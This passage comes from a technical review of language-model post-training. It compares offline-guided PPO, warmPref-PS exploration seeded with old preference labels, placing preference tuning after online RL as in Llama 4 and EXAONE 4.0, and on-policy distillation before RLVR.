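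All the runs used a base model that had already learned from a few demonstrations, and trained a small set of added weights called an adapter. The researchers first trained one adapter by SFT on 2,000 more demonstrations. They then compared four ways of using PPO:

- Plain PPO started with a new adapter and used no further demonstrations.
- PPO from SFT continued training the SFT adapter.
- Reference-guided PPO started with a new adapter and added a penalty for differing from the frozen SFT model.
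- Data-guided PPO started with a new adapter and added an imitation loss on the demonstrations.

In the two guided versions, the extra loss had full weight for the first 100,000 environment steps. Its weight then fell to zero over the next 200,000 steps and stayed there. The table gives success rates on familiar scenes and on scenes with new visual conditions, instructions or required actions.

| Training | Online steps | Familiar scenes | New scenes, average | New actions only |
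|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Plain PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| PPO from SFT | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Data-guided PPO | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reference-guided PPO | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Plain PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Reference-guided PPO needed half as many online steps to match plain PPO. PPO started from SFT had a large initial advantage but improved slowly, and it did worse than plain PPO on new actions. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter fitted closely to the demonstrations becomes harder for RL to change. A temporary penalty gives the model the same information without starting training from those weights.

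The comparison leaves out the most familiar set-up for language models, starting from the SFT model and also penalising distance from it. The penalty might have helped that run too, or made the model even slower to adapt.

The results are also uncertain because most configurations had only two training runs and some had one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, guided PPO scored 0.68 on familiar scenes and 0.52 on new ones, worse than plain PPO. A weight of 0.6 gave the results in the table. It is odd that weak guidance would perform worse than none, so variation between runs may be large. The best weight was also the highest tested with the fading schedule, so a higher one might do better.

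The method is attractive when each online step is slow or expensive, as with robots. A language-model developer could try the same idea by adding a DPO loss on existing preference pairs early in a GRPO run, then fading it out.

### Old comparisons as a prior for exploration

Offline comparisons can also help decide which answers to try next. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward. Each option is a vector of features $a$, and its average reward is $\langle a,\theta\rangle$, the inner product of $a$ and an unknown vector $\theta$. For a language model, the options stand for possible answers and the rewards for a user's scores.

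Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, works as follows:

1. Start with a broad probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$.
2. Update it using the old comparisons. The result is the prior for the online phase.
3. Draw one value of $\theta$ at random from the current distribution and choose the option that would be best if that value were true.
4. Observe the reward, update the distribution and return to step 3.

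The random draw makes the learner explore where the old comparisons are inconclusive, because successive draws differ there and lead it to try different options. Where the comparisons are clear, the draws agree, so the learner stops trying poor options.

How much the old comparisons should count depends on the person who made them. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a labeller's competence with two numbers, written here as $b$ and $\kappa$:

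$$p(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(b\,\langle a-a',\vartheta\rangle\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\theta,\,I/\kappa^2\big)$$

The first, $b$, measures how deliberate the labeller is. At $b=0$ the labeller chooses at random, and at very high values always picks the answer that seems better. The second, $\kappa$, measures how much the labeller knows. The labeller judges by $\vartheta$, their own, possibly mistaken, version of $\theta$, and a higher $\kappa$ brings $\vartheta$ closer to $\theta$.

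Suppose one of two answers is better by 1 point, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a knowledgeable labeller prefers the first in seven of ten comparisons. The probability that the first answer is better is then 98% if the labeller is careful ($b=1$), but only 60% if the labeller is careless ($b=0.1$). A learner that treated a careless labeller as careful would too rarely retry answers that are worth another try.

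More labels from the same person can compensate for carelessness but not for mistaken beliefs. With $\kappa=1$, even unlimited comparisons from one labeller reveal only that person's $\vartheta$, which typically differs from $\theta$ by about 1 in each feature. Correcting that difference requires different labellers or new rewards.

Agnihotri and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the best option. For two options that differ by 1 point, with no initial preference and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives 3 comparisons at $b=1$ and 30 at $b=0.1$. These figures are too low unless all the labels agree. At $b=1$ each label is right 73% of the time, so the majority of three labels is right only 82% of the time.

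With many options, the bound grows with the inverse square of the rarest option's frequency in the data. For 100 equally common options and the same 5% error, its first term alone is about 920,000 comparisons. A language model has far more possible answers, so a practical version has to generalise between similar ones. Agnihotri and colleagues propose an approximate loss that does not depend on the number of options. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to sequences of actions in an environment whose behaviour is also unknown.

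This approach suits a developer who pays for every new score and has old labels of uneven quality. It can also adapt a general model to one person. The old comparisons then come from the wider population, and $\kappa$ describes how closely that person's tastes match everyone else's.

### Online RL first, preference tuning last

Meta reversed the usual order for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO. Meta found that SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much, which restricted exploration during RL and lowered accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. It therefore removed more than half of the SFT data as too easy, and continually filtered the RL prompts to keep only medium and hard ones as the model improved. The final DPO stage dealt with remaining problems with response quality.

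Meta gives no scores comparing this order with the usual one, and the new recipe also changed the data. In the Olmo 3 and Thomson results, however, DPO raised pass@k or reward@k, and Olmo 3's reasoning model had a higher average after RL when DPO came first. Meta's experience is a good reason to check for lost variety after DPO, but not to assume that every DPO stage causes it.

LG AI Research put preference training last for a different reason. *EXAONE 4.0* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 1.2 and 32 billion parameters that first went through SFT and online RL on maths, code, science and instruction following. The RL rewards came mostly from automatic checks and did not include human preferences. RL specialised the models in reasoning, but their performance on other kinds of task declined, so the developers added preference training to restore it.

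The model that came out of RL wrote 4 to 16 answers per prompt for the new preference data, which kept the pairs close to its current behaviour. Training then had two parts:

- The first aimed to shorten reasoning without making it less accurate. For problems with verifiable answers, the developers chose the shortest correct answer as the preferred one.
- The second used a preference score and a check that the answer stayed in one language. For reasoning prompts, the developers judged only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. They also reused some data from the first part to keep training stable.

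Shortening reasoning without losing accuracy is difficult. Even the finished 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 model scored 85.3 on AIME 2025 with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens and 74.8 with up to 32,000, though the same cut made almost no difference on a coding benchmark. Choosing short answers only from the correct ones protects accuracy better than rewarding brevity alone. *EXAONE 4.0* reports scores only for the finished models, so it is unclear how much of the earlier decline the preference stage reversed.

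LG appears to have kept this order for K-EXAONE, the mixture-of-experts model introduced in *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026). A published summary of the report lists the stages as SFT, RL and preference learning.

Meta gives a reason to avoid heavy DPO before RL, while LG gives a reason to do preference training after it. A developer who accepts only LG's reason could run DPO both before and after RL. A final preference stage is most useful when RL has damaged something its reward did not measure, as it did with Olmo 3 Instruct's AlpacaEval score. The preference pairs should come from the model after RL, and the developer should test reasoning again after the final stage, because it can also undo earlier gains.

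### On-policy distillation before RLVR

Preference training may be the wrong preparation if the model can't yet solve the tasks at all. Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that makes useful behaviour reachable from training that improves behaviour the model can already produce, and usually place offline preference optimisation in the second group. SFT on a stronger model's solutions is the usual way to add new behaviour before RLVR. In on-policy distillation, a newer alternative, a teacher model assesses every token of the student's own answers.

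For each token the student writes, the signal is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. Unlike GRPO, this method gives separate feedback at each token. It requires the teacher's probabilities, so a teacher that returns only text cannot be used.

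Acikgoz and colleagues found that distilled models outperformed SFT models after RLVR, although the SFT models had started slightly more accurate on average. The SFT models stopped improving after about 100 steps, while the distilled models were still improving when training ended.

The best distilled model had only 50 steps of distillation before RLVR. Longer distillation lowered accuracy, even though the student's token probabilities kept getting closer to the teacher's. A developer should therefore stop distillation when accuracy peaks.

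The comparison did not include a DPO model, so it does not show whether distillation prepares a model for RL better than preference training does. Distillation's advantage over SFT may not hold generally, since in Shen's geometry experiment the distilled and SFT models finished RL at about the same level.

The order of training mattered a great deal. When RLVR came first, it raised the student's score to 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%, but distillation from that teacher then cut it to 28.4%. Distillation rewards similarity to the teacher rather than correctness, so it can probably undo successful behaviours the student learned during RLVR.

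RLVR on the teacher worked much better. It raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and students learned part of the improvement. The table shows the student's accuracy after 200 steps of distillation, with and without a short round of SFT first.

| Preparation | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Short SFT for the student | 35.3% |
| RLVR for the teacher | 42.2% |
| Both | 43.8% |

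The last result roughly matches the 43.1% that the best student reached through distillation followed by RLVR. The two approaches did not use equal total compute, and RL takes more compute per step on a 14-billion-parameter teacher than on a 4-billion-parameter student, but a developer can use one improved teacher for several students. The student did better with an 8-billion-parameter teacher (32.7%) than with a 32-billion-parameter one (29.3%), so a larger teacher is not a simple substitute for this extra training.

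Large developers have moved in this direction. Lambert and Timbers describe a shift in 2026 from a single sequence of SFT, DPO and RL to training many specialist models, and the rise of distillation from several teachers at once. In such a recipe, developers train the specialists with online RL and then distil them into the final model.

### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Scores or labels | Teacher | New answers |
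|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | New ones every round | No | One large batch per round |
| HyPO | Existing comparisons only | No | At every step, but unscored |
| Offline-guided PPO | Demonstrations and an online reward | A frozen SFT model in the reference-guided version | At every step, possibly for fewer steps |
| Old comparisons as a prior | A score for each new answer, and an estimate of the labellers' competence | No | Few, chosen for what they would reveal |
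| RL, then preference tuning | An RL reward, then a preference scorer | No | A full online run, then one batch |
| Distillation, then RLVR | A verifier for the second stage | Yes, with access to its token probabilities | At every step of both stages |

If the main shortage is labels, HyPO makes better use of existing ones, and warmPref-PS selects new ones carefully. If generation is the bottleneck, repeated DPO is easier to manage because each batch can run whenever GPUs are free. A developer with a verifier, a suitable teacher and enough GPUs should also test short distillation as a starting point for RLVR, alongside the SFT and DPO checkpoints.
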